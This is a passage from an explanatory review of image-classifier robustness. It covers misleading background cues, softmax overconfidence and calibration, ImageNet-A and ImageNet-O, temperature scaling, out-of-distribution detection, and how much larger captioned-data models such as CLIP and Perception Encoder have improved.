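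Wang and colleagues also found that models trained only on ImageNet labels lost less accuracy than comparable CLIP models. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 lost about 10 percentage points when trained on ImageNet, but between 14 and 21 when trained as a CLIP model. The researchers conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to the shortcuts in CounterAnimal, although the choice of backgrounds favoured the ImageNet models.

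By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP models more robust than simple classifiers to misleading cues, including 50 from Neuhaus and colleagues' work on ImageNet. Together, the two results suggest that each kind of model learns the shortcuts in its own training data, so a test built from one model's failures can make another look safer than it is.

Training a model on captions instead of fixed labels doesn't remove the problem. If captions that mention polar bears nearly always come with pictures of snow, a model can match many of those captions to their pictures by detecting the snow. Wang and colleagues proved this for a simplified model and then tested it on nine classes of object, each shown on its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures. CLIP models trained further on captions were no more robust to changed background colours than models trained with ordinary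 labels, even when the captions named the colour.

### Misleading cues in models that answer questions

Multimodal language models combine an image network with a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) measured how much the answers of five such models depend on things that usually accompany an object. For each object, they used GPT-4 to list things that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and a detector to rank photographs by how clearly each one appeared.

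The researchers then asked each model whether the object was in the picture, using the photographs with the strongest and weakest signs of the cue. For each object, they report the cue that made the most difference. The table shows how often each model answered "yes", averaged over 100 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Object and cue present | Object present, no cue | Cue present, no object | Neither present |
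|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

All five models, including Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, missed more objects when the cue was missing and more often reported objects that weren't there when it was present. The four open models are small, with 7 to 11 billion weights, and the study didn't include the largest models of 2026, which may do better.

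Some of the associations from ImageNet-A reappear here. A feeder was the strongest cue for LLaVA to report a bird that wasn't there, raising the rate of these false reports by 18.3 percentage points. In all five models, a branch was the most influential cue for recognizing howler monkeys, and without one accuracy fell by between 4 points (Qwen2-VL) and 37 points (Llama 3.2). The models depended much less on any cue to recognize shovels, with drops of 5 to 8 points, and snow wasn't the most influential cue for any of them.

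Drops of a few points for a single class may be due to chance. Each figure compares two groups of 50 photographs, and picking out the largest of many differences tends to exaggerate its size. The agreement about branches is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the detector ranks the photographs the same way for every model, and photographs without a branch may be harder to classify for other reasons. The averages over 100 classes are more reliable, and Hosseini and colleagues report that the differences were larger than those from random rankings.

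The team also tried to correct three of the models by changing their instructions. Telling them to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading background cues didn't close the gap, and it raised LLaVA's rate of false reports when a cue was present from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking them to describe the picture first cut this rate to 5.6%, but LLaVA then recognised only 72.0% of the objects shown without their usual cue, down from 85.2%. Even naming the strongest cue in the question made little difference.

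One likely reason is that the dependence begins before the language model is involved. When Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the output of an image network, the share of objects they recognised also fell without the usual cues, by about 6 percentage points on average. That is close to the loss they measured for the whole of Qwen2-VL on the same photographs.

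## Why wrong answers come with high confidence

A misleading texture or background may explain why a network labelled a dragonfly "manhole cover", but not why it was 99% confident. That confidence comes partly from the softmax formula, which turns a classifier's scores into shares of 100%.

### What the percentage compares

Suppose a classifier gives three labels the scores 10, 5 and 3. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of 99.2%, 0.7% and 0.1%.

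The scores 0, −5 and −7 give exactly the same shares, because only the differences between scores matter. A label that scores 5 higher than another always gets a share about 148 times (*e*⁵) as large. So the 99.2% would not measure how much the picture resembles the first label, even if the scores did. A picture that fits the first label badly and the other two even worse can get the same figure as a perfect match.

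Training tends to widen the gaps between scores. It raises the correct label's share on each training picture, which can always rise further because the formula never reaches 100%. The weights therefore keep changing after the network has learned to label the picture correctly. If the three scores double to 20, 10 and 6, the label stays the same and the confidence rises to 99.995%.

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to choose one even when the object isn't on the list, though its confidence can be low. With 1,000 labels, the largest share could in principle be as low as 0.1%, if the classifier spread its shares evenly. But ordinary training never includes an example where an even spread is the right output, because every training picture belongs to one of the 1,000 classes. When ResNet-50 processed the picture of verdigris, "jigsaw puzzle" only had to score well above the other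 999 labels to get 99%.

Vision-language models score how similar a picture is to each written label, then use a formula called softmax to turn the scores into percentages. These percentages depend on how much the scores are multiplied first. If the similarity is 0.30 for "lynx" and 0.25 for "fox", softmax gives "lynx" 51%, but if both scores are first multiplied by 100, it gives "lynx" 99%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that the raw scores give nearly equal percentages, and that finding the right multiplier requires labelled pictures from the place where the model will be used.

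### Calibration and the option to abstain

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. To measure how far a classifier is from this, researchers usually sort its answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

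Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 80%, and the other 400 fall in a bin where both are 60%. The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model's confidence helps find its mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be calibrated just by returning the base rate for every input. The program that labels every forest photograph "other" would be perfectly calibrated if its confidence were always 95%, but it would never find a lynx.

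Hendrycks and colleagues used two measures to evaluate networks of different sizes and designs on ImageNet-A. One was a calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so that large gaps count for more. The other was accuracy when a network answers only the pictures it is most confident about. The networks' low overall accuracy limits how good either result could be.

A ResNet-50 with 2.17% accuracy labels about 163 of the 7,500 photographs correctly, so it could only be calibrated if its average confidence were about 2%. Abstaining when unsure can't make such an inaccurate classifier reliable. Even if it answered only the 750 photographs it was most confident about, and all 163 correct answers were among them, its accuracy would be 22%. For one ResNeXt-101 whose accuracy with abstention has been plotted, the same calculation gives at most 58.5%.

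Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older networks, including a ResNet-50, with three newer ones. On ImageNet-A, the older networks' calibration became much worse, while the newer ones' stayed about the same. The set is an unfair test of ResNet-50's calibration too.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence was too low, giving a calibration error of 9.4 percentage points. On harder pictures, its accuracy fell more than its confidence, which brought the two closer together. Neural networks are therefore not always overconfident on ordinary photographs.

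The result didn't hold for medical pictures. When Hekler and colleagues trained networks further on photographs of skin lesions and then distorted the test pictures, calibration error rose along with the error rate, even for ConvNeXt. They suggest that the stability on ImageNet comes from training on huge numbers of similar pictures, which a specialised project may not have.

### ImageNet-O and objects with no label

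ImageNet-O tests whether low confidence can reveal that an object isn't on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues took a larger version of ImageNet, with about 22,000 classes, and removed the standard 1,000. They kept pictures that a ResNet-50 still assigned to one of those 1,000 classes with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. For example, *Tyrannosaurus rex* isn't among the 1,000 classes, but the similar-looking triceratops is. Earlier tests had used textures, scenes or computer-generated blobs, and a program could recognise some of these as unusual from small-scale pixel patterns alone.

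The researchers compared the 2,000 pictures of unknown objects with 10,000 ordinary validation photographs, 50 from each of 200 classes on the list. They ranked all 12,000 pictures by confidence, lowest first. A good detector would put the unknown objects at the top. If every picture down to a given point in the ranking counts as a report of an unknown object, that point has a precision and a recall.

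The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100%, while a random one scores about 16.67% because 2,000 of the 12,000 pictures show unknown objects.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% | 15.44% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% | 16.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% | 16.20% |
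| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 18.00% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.90% |
| DeiT-base (vision transformer) | 28.2% | 24.8% |

On the easier tests, low confidence had been a fairly good warning, but here ResNet-50's confidence was no better than a random ranking at separating the two groups. This result exaggerates the general problem, as with ImageNet-A, because the filter removed every unknown object that had received low confidence. But AlexNet and DenseNet-121, which had no part in the filtering, also scored near chance, so different networks tend to be confidently wrong about the same unknown objects.

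Better designs helped less on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-A. Training ResNet-50 on about 14 million pictures with 21,000 labels before its usual training raised its AUPR from 16.20% to 21.86%. The extra pictures overlapped with ImageNet-O, so part of that gain may have come from familiarity.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried ranking pictures by the largest raw score instead of the largest share. A raw score shows whether the winning label scored high or merely higher than the rest. The softmax discards this information, so using raw scores should have helped if the softmax were the main problem. The change lowered DenseNet-121's AUPR from 16.1% to 15.8%, raised a ResNeXt-101's from 20.5% to 20.6%, and gave slightly worse results overall across more than ten models. The discarded information was of little use on these pictures because the network had already given the wrong label a high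 score.

### How many kinds of image a network accepts as a cat

In a March 2026 preprint, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold and usually include an image if the network gives the class more than 90% confidence.

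Nobody can list all these images, so the researchers collected samples. They started with an image of random pixels, changed the pixels step by step to raise the confidence for a class such as "cat", and stopped when it passed the threshold. After repeating this from many starting images, they estimated in how many independent directions the results varied, using a measure called the participation ratio:

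$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. If images vary equally in three directions, $d$ is 3. If the variances are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, $d$ is 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

The generated images looked like noise. For an ordinary network trained on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while actual photographs of one class varied in about 10. On ImageNet, with the confidence threshold lowered to 80%, the images generated for a ResNet-50 varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while photographs of a class varied in about 20. For CLIP, which was tested with a similarity threshold, the figure was more than 135,000, and it was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

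Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently classify vastly more images as cats than people would. A person and a network may agree on nearly every photograph of a cat and still have very different concepts of one. The researchers think this also gives rise to adversarial examples. If the images that a network classifies as cats extend through nearly all of image space, then some of them lie very close to any photograph of a dog, and an attacker can reach one by changing the photograph only slightly.

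The researchers tested the idea on 18 networks that differed in how well they withstood attacks. The more resistant networks had lower-dimensional sets, and a random image had to be changed more before they confidently accepted it. In one network that resisted attacks on 71% of pictures, some images from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. But even the most resistant networks had an average dimension of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs.

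The comparison between people and networks is uneven because the researchers searched for unusual images that the networks would accept, but used existing photographs for people. People would also recognise drawings, blurred copies and cats in impossible colours, so 10 is too low for the human concept. Correcting it probably wouldn't close the gap, though, since people don't see a cat in random noise.

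The participation ratio also counts directions of variation, not volume. The random starting images already vary in every direction, and small changes to them leave most of that variation in place. The result shows that images a network classifies confidently can be found near all sorts of random images, but not that the network classifies most random images confidently.

The trend across the 18 networks is a correlation, and part of it may come from the 90% confidence threshold. Attack-resistant networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to pictures they label correctly, so the threshold excludes more of their images.

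The noise images show that a system can give a label more than 90% confidence when the image looks nothing like the object named. But this work doesn't explain why the dragonfly photograph was labelled "manhole cover", because that photograph is neither noise nor an altered picture.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy is to divide every score by the same number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

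$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the scores 10, 5 and 3 become 5, 2.5 and 1.5, and the top label's confidence drops from 99.2% to 89.9%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. Engineers choose $T$ using labelled pictures kept out of training. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the labels, so it can't correct a wrong label.

The method works well on pictures like those used to choose the temperature. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points. The ImageNet figures come from Hekler and colleagues, and those for satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud come from Lehmann and colleagues.

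| Networks | Test pictures | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary ImageNet | 9.4 | 1.6 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary ImageNet | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| First trained on satellite or aerial images | Cloudy | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| First trained on everyday photographs | Cloudy | 24.1 | 25.1 |

Lehmann and colleagues took 16 image networks, left their weights unchanged and trained a new final layer for each task. They used 400 clear pictures to choose the temperature, a number that scales a network's confidence. On clear pictures, calibration errors averaged less than 4 points even without this scaling. Moderately severe cloud reduced average accuracy from 84% to 34%, but confidence fell much less, and a temperature chosen on clear pictures couldn't close the gap between confidence and accuracy.

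Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse, as Hekler and colleagues found when they tested ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A. ConvNeXt was underconfident on ordinary photographs, so scaling raised its confidence, and that increase was too large for ImageNet-A. Scaling still improved the calibration of ResNet-50 and the older vision transformer on ImageNet-A, but less than on ordinary photographs.

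These failures also affect anyone who estimates a model's accuracy from its average confidence instead of checking its answers against labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Guillory and others, who found that such estimates get worse under natural distribution shift.

Adding some unrelated pictures when choosing the temperature may help. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested 420 models on eight tasks, including camera-trap photographs from new locations. They added pictures of textures, about one for every ten ordinary pictures. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, but often made it worse on familiar pictures. Lehmann and colleagues didn't try this variant, which might have done better on their cloudy images.

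Another option is to average the shares of several models. Roschewitz and colleagues found that groups of three models were better calibrated than single ones, both on familiar pictures and under shift. The best results came from models first trained on very large collections. Adding the texture pictures often made results worse for such groups. Lehmann and colleagues averaged five versions of the final layer and got a smaller benefit. For one satellite model, averaging reduced the error by 2.6 points under moderately severe cloud but increased it by 2.7 under the heaviest. All five versions used the same underlying network, so they probably shared many of its mistakes.

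### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of every answer by the same rule. An out-of-distribution detector is instead meant to flag individual pictures that are unlike the training images, so that a person can check them. The simplest detector flags answers with low confidence, so it misses unknown objects that get confident labels, as tests on ImageNet-O show.

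Other detectors use the numbers the network computes internally. One method measures how far a picture's numbers are from those of the nearest training pictures and flags the picture if the distance is large. Lehmann and colleagues consider this approach promising for satellite images but didn't test it.

Their results also show that the internal numbers of networks first trained on satellite or aerial images changed less under cloud, noise or blur than those of networks trained on everyday photographs. On a measure where 1 means that the pattern of numbers across pictures is unchanged, the satellite networks averaged about 0.82 and the others 0.61. A detector that relies on those changes may therefore have a weaker signal in the satellite networks.

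Some detectors also need sample pictures of unfamiliar things for tuning, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues left out ODIN, a well-known method. A detector tuned on textures may still fail to flag an animal that isn't on the classifier's list but resembles one that is, as *Tyrannosaurus rex* resembles triceratops.

Models that reply in words don't need a fixed list of labels, but they too make more mistakes on unfamiliar pictures. *OODBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, released in 2024, had an accuracy of 86.7% on familiar images, 74.9% on a set of unfamiliar ones and 58.9% on a harder set, where random guessing would give about 50%. These scores don't measure how well a model recognises that a picture is unfamiliar.

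### Declining to answer

A reject option lets a classifier return no label. One way to build it is to add a "none of these" label. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this was fairly common before neural networks. A neural network, however, needs training pictures for the extra label. No collection can cover everything that might appear in front of a camera, so the network may still give a new kind of object one of the ordinary labels.

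The other way is to set a minimum confidence and send every picture below it to a person. This catches mistakes that the classifier makes with low confidence. But the classifier labeled the dragonfly with 99% confidence, so that picture would be among the last sent for checking.

Lehmann and colleagues tested this by dropping the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. As the simulated damage to the pictures got worse, the gain in accuracy shrank to zero, and it turned slightly negative for some networks. The gain had to shrink somewhat, because average accuracy under the heaviest cloud was only 15%. Even if every dropped answer had been wrong, accuracy would have risen only to 16.7%.

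A second measure compares a network's ranking of its answers by confidence with a perfect ranking, at every possible cutoff rather than for a fixed number of dropped answers. It is zero when the two rankings match. It rose from 0.038 on clear pictures to 0.187 under moderately severe cloud and 0.201 under the heaviest cloud, so confidence did become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

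Averaged over all the kinds of damage, at least 9.9% of the networks' answers were wrong and had more than 90% confidence. A program that accepted every answer above 90% confidence would have recorded all of these errors without human review.

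## What larger models and more data have changed

In 2019, a ResNet-50 labelled about 2% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly. In 2025, a vision-language model from Meta scored 92.6% zero-shot. Most of this rise came with much larger networks and captioned pictures from the web, while better training on the original ImageNet photographs explains little of it.

### What the first remedies achieved

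Hendrycks and colleagues first tried data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the photographs. Hiding a random square of each picture raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 4.4%, and blending pairs of pictures and their labels (Mixup) raised it to 6.6%. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, worked best. It raised accuracy to 7.3%, or about 550 correct labels among 7,500 photographs, up from about 160. Training on restyled images, meant to reduce texture bias, added only about ten correct labels.

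Adding labelled pictures helped somewhat more. A ResNet-50 first trained on roughly ten times the usual number reached 11.41% accuracy. The kind of picture also mattered, as one first trained on a large collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches reached only 1.56%.

The team also trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, or about 30 hard photographs per class, but its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. The network evidently wasn't making one systematic mistake that a few dozen examples could correct, which fits the wide variety of wrong labels it had given dragonflies.

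Changing the network's design had the largest effect.

| Change | Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-50 | 2.17% |
| Best augmentation (CutMix) | ResNet-50 | 7.3% |
| Ten times as many labelled pictures | ResNet-50 | 11.41% |
| More layers | ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Different convolutional blocks | Res2Net-50 | 14.59% |
| Different blocks and more layers | Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
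| Vision transformer | DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better designs were a promising way to make models more robust. But their comparison favours new designs, because they had selected photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. DeiT's developers had also trained it with heavy data augmentation, including Mixup, which had raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about four percentage points.

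### Training on pictures and captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the web. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Most of the queries came from Wikipedia, but the team added any missing terms from WordNet, the database that also supplied ImageNet's classes. CLIP's training pictures therefore probably included most of the things that ImageNet tests.

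The team first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each caption. This was slow, because people can describe the same picture in many ways. They switched to an easier task, called contrastive training, in which the network only has to match each caption to its picture.

Each training step uses a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions. An image network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a text network turns each caption into a list of the same length. The program calculates the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every picture $i$ and every caption $j$ as the cosine of the angle between their lists. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, which gives about 1.07 billion pairings, of which 32,768 are correct.

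The program multiplies the similarities by a number $a$ and applies the softmax. Suppose a photograph of a dragonfly has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, 0.25 to a caption about a damselfly and 0.10 to one about a truck. With $a$ at its starting value of about 14.3, the shares are 64.6%, 31.6% and 3.7%. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to raise the 64.6%. It does the same in the other direction, so that each caption also picks out its own picture. The quantity it reduces is

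$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{a s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{a s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{a s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{a s_{ji}}}\right)$$

The model learns little from the truck caption in this example because that caption's share is already small. It learns more from the damselfly caption, and a larger batch is more likely to contain such a close alternative.

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a dragonfly". In this way it matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels.

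*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) compares one of the smaller CLIP models with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The CLIP model is less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 63.38% against 77.21%, but about seven times as accurate on ImageNet-A, at 31.44% against 4.47%. The ImageNet-A comparison is somewhat unfair to the ResNet-101, which is closely related to the network used to filter that set.

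Radford and colleagues also adapted CLIP to ImageNet by keeping its image network unchanged and training a simple classifier on top, using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, but accuracy on the hard pictures in ImageNet-A fell by 1.9. They suggested that the classifier might be using cues that work only on ImageNet, but said they had no confident explanation.

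### Scores above 90%

The Meta model that reached 92.6% is the largest version of Perception Encoder. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained it contrastively on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and then on 22 million captioned videos. Their paper, *Perception Encoder*, compares it with SigLIP 2, a similar family of models from Google. All the scores in the table are zero-shot.

| Model | Weights in image network | Image width in pixels | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
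|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, small | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP 2, medium | 0.3 billion | 384 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 0.3 billion | 336 | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 1.1 billion | 384 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 1.9 billion | 448 | 85.4% | 92.6% |

The largest models score higher on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet. ImageNet-A has fewer classes, and they are harder to confuse with each other, so the higher score doesn't mean that the hard photographs are easier for these models to classify.

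Scores on ImageNet-A rose from 2% to 85.6% in about two years. The higher score belongs to BASIC, a private Google model from 2021, and the best models have gained about seven points since then.

The small models are about seven points behind the largest on ordinary photographs but 30 to 36 points behind on ImageNet-A. Part of this larger gap could come from the smaller images they use, since the objects in ImageNet-A are often small. But BASIC also uses images 224 pixels wide, and so does LiT-22B, a Google model with about 22 billion weights that scores 90.1%, so low resolution doesn't prevent a high score if the network is large enough.

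Training data matters as well as model size. The small Perception Encoder and DeiT-base are vision transformers of about the same size, but the Perception Encoder scores 62.4%, while DeiT-base, which was trained only on ImageNet, scores 28.2%.

### Were the test photographs in the training data?

Models like CLIP train on pictures from the public web, the same source as the ImageNet-A photographs. Their training data might include some of the test photographs, with captions that name the object. A model could then label those photographs correctly because it had memorised them, and its score would overstate how well it recognises objects in new photographs.

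According to *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024), CLIP's developers looked for duplicates and found no significant overlap between their training data and ImageNet. But nobody outside OpenAI can fully check this because the training data is private.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could check more directly because they used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. In it they found near-duplicates (copies with at most small shifts or crops) of only 5 of the 7,500 test photographs in ImageNet-A, compared with 10 that had near-duplicates in ImageNet's own training set. Memorising all five would raise a model's accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than 0.1 percentage points.

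A model might also benefit from pictures that are very similar to the test photographs without being copies. To measure this, the team trained a small CLIP model on about 200 million LAION pictures plus ImageNet's training set. They then removed every picture that resembled an ImageNet-A photograph more closely than any picture in ImageNet's training set did, and retrained the model from scratch. This removed 138,852 pictures, but accuracy on ImageNet-A fell only from 23.33% to 22.99%.

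The same procedure did find an effect on a test made of sketches, where accuracy fell from 50.21% to 44.78% after 8.3 million pictures were removed from the training data. So the method can detect a benefit from similar training pictures, which makes the tiny change on ImageNet-A more convincing.

This is good evidence that duplicates and very similar pictures don't explain that model's score, but the model got fewer than a quarter of the photographs right. Models that score above 90% were trained on billions of pictures, which may include more copies of the test photographs, and larger networks can also memorise more.

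Wrong labels in ImageNet-A are another reason to treat the 92.6% score with caution. If Guo's estimate of their number is right, which is uncertain, a model could reach that score only by repeating some of them. It could do so because it saw the photographs with their original tags in training, or because it makes the same mistakes as the people who named the photographs. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the test was in the training data.

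### Wider coverage or better recognition?

A model may also do better because its training pictures show each object in many more situations, such as dragonflies on hands, car bonnets and fishing rods. This can help even if the test photographs weren't in the training data.

There is fairly strong evidence that CLIP's robustness depends mostly on the choice of training pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports experiments that varied the possible causes separately. The number of pictures, the use of captions and the contrastive method contributed little or nothing.

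OpenAI trained a small CLIP model on its private collection of pictures, and others trained the same model on LAION-400M, a collection of about the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that OpenAI's version scores 63.38% on ordinary ImageNet and the LAION version 62.94%, but on ImageNet-A the scores are 31.44% and 21.64%. The difference comes from something about OpenAI's pictures. They might cover unusual situations better, but they might also include more of the test photographs, which outsiders cannot rule out because the collection is private.

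Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed 50 to 150 million pictures at a time from their LAION training set. Removing the pictures most similar to a test set reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. When they halved the set by dropping the pictures least similar to six ImageNet tests, accuracy on ImageNet-A barely fell, from 21.68% to 21.6%. So pictures unlike the test contributed almost nothing to the score. A model trained on the web may therefore do worse on things people rarely photograph and post, such as the back half of a deer at night.

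But coverage can't explain all the differences between models' scores. All three sizes of Perception Encoder trained on the same 5.4 billion captioned pictures, and their scores range from 62.4% to 92.6%. The smaller two went through the pictures fewer times, and the smallest used lower resolution, but a larger network probably also learns more from the same pictures.

Bolya and colleagues found further gains from changing the training method while keeping the pictures and the amount of computation fixed. Five changes, such as larger batches and a final stage at higher resolution, together added about 5 percentage points to the average over six ImageNet tests, including ImageNet-A, but only about 2 points on ordinary ImageNet. Better recognition is the more likely explanation, because the training pictures were the same and so their coverage was no wider. The LAION-C experiment supports this,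 because the best models matched or beat people on distortions that hardly ever occur on the web.

The gains on ImageNet-A probably come from both wider coverage and better recognition. It is unknown how much the newest models also gain from training on copies of the test photographs, because the only direct test used a much weaker model.

### General chat models as classifiers

Many people now show pictures to general chat models instead of using a dedicated classifier. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on 31,250 ordinary ImageNet photographs from 625 classes. They also had people relabel the photographs, listing every ImageNet object in each. The table compares the two best chat models with SigLIP 2 and with EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.

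| Model | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (chat model) | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o (chat model) | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% |

Better labels nearly halved the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02, from about 14 points to 8. Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct on the 4.3% of photographs that showed nothing from ImageNet's list, so part of each model's score with the new labels is automatic. But that rule applied to every model, so it can't by itself explain why the chat models gained so much more than EVA-02.

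The scores also depend heavily on the answer choices. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o was right 99.6% of the time when it had to choose between the original label and three random alternatives. Its accuracy fell to 90.7% when the alternatives were labels that EVA-02 tended to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when it had to choose from all 1,000 labels. A chat model's accuracy on a short list of species can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a long one.

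Unlike an ordinary classifier, a chat model can give an answer that isn't on the list of labels, even when told not to. GPT-4o did this on 3.4% of the photographs whose only new label matched the original, and on 16.4% of those that showed nothing on the list. It once answered "seagull", for example, which isn't an ImageNet label. Such answers could help flag unfamiliar objects, but GPT-4o still chose a label from the list for more than 80% of the photographs where none was right.

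These results don't show how chat models would do on ImageNet-A, because Kisel and colleagues tested them only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and the strongest chat models of 2026 may well do better. The team wanted to test GPT-5 instead, but technical problems prevented a reliable test.

### What a high score doesn't cover

The model that scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A identifies only 41.1% of the photographs in a species test drawn from iNaturalist. SigLIP 2's largest version scores 31.5% on the same test, and the small versions of the two models score 25.9% and 16.9%, respectively.

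In ImageNet-A, a model has to distinguish a dragonfly from 199 very different things. In the iNaturalist test, it has to identify the species, and the alternatives may differ only in the pattern of veins on a wing. A monitoring project often needs the species, so it could avoid every absurd error and still record the wrong dragonfly most of the time. However, these are zero-shot scores, so they don't show what the models could do after training on labelled photographs of the species.

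The model's 41.1% on the species test is weak evidence that it did not memorise its ImageNet-A test photographs, many of which also come from iNaturalist. If it had memorised large numbers of iNaturalist photographs with their names, it should have scored higher on the species test. The evidence is weak because the model could have seen copies of the photographs with captions that used common names.

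Larger models have also gained much less on satellite images. On RESISC, a test of satellite scenes, Perception Encoder's small version scores 72.7% and its largest 75.8%. The difference is 3 points, compared with 30 on ImageNet-A, so a larger general model probably won't help nearly as much with mapping land cover.

Training against crafted attacks hasn't solved natural errors either. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, audited 22 vision-language models, including six versions of CLIP hardened by further training on adversarial examples. The hardened versions averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A, lower than the ordinary CLIP models. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had also done slightly worse than the ordinary one. SigLIP 2 was the most robust family in the audit.

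Text in the scene causes errors that classifiers trained only on fixed labels are less likely to make. Because CLIP learned to match pictures with words, a note with the word "dog" stuck to a cat can lead it to label the cat a dog. Jia and colleagues tested this with 1,000 photographs of objects that had the wrong name printed or handwritten on a label. The hardened versions of CLIP averaged only 31.6% accuracy. Maps of the image regions that influenced the answers showed CLIP relying on the text instead of the object. SigLIP 2 relied on the text less, but still used it when the object was unclear.

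This could matter in the field, since many camera traps print the date, the temperature and sometimes the site name on every photograph. The audit didn't test such text. A date is unlikely to suggest an animal, but a site name like "Bear Creek" might, so it would be sensible to crop out the printed strip before running a vision-language model.

The audit also used computer-generated pictures of animals in odd situations, such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day. Choosing from ten animals, CLIP models averaged 38.25% accuracy on these pictures. The researchers had searched automatically for descriptions that led to errors, so this figure, like the early scores on ImageNet-A, exaggerates how often such errors would occur in ordinary use.

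### Why small models matter in the field

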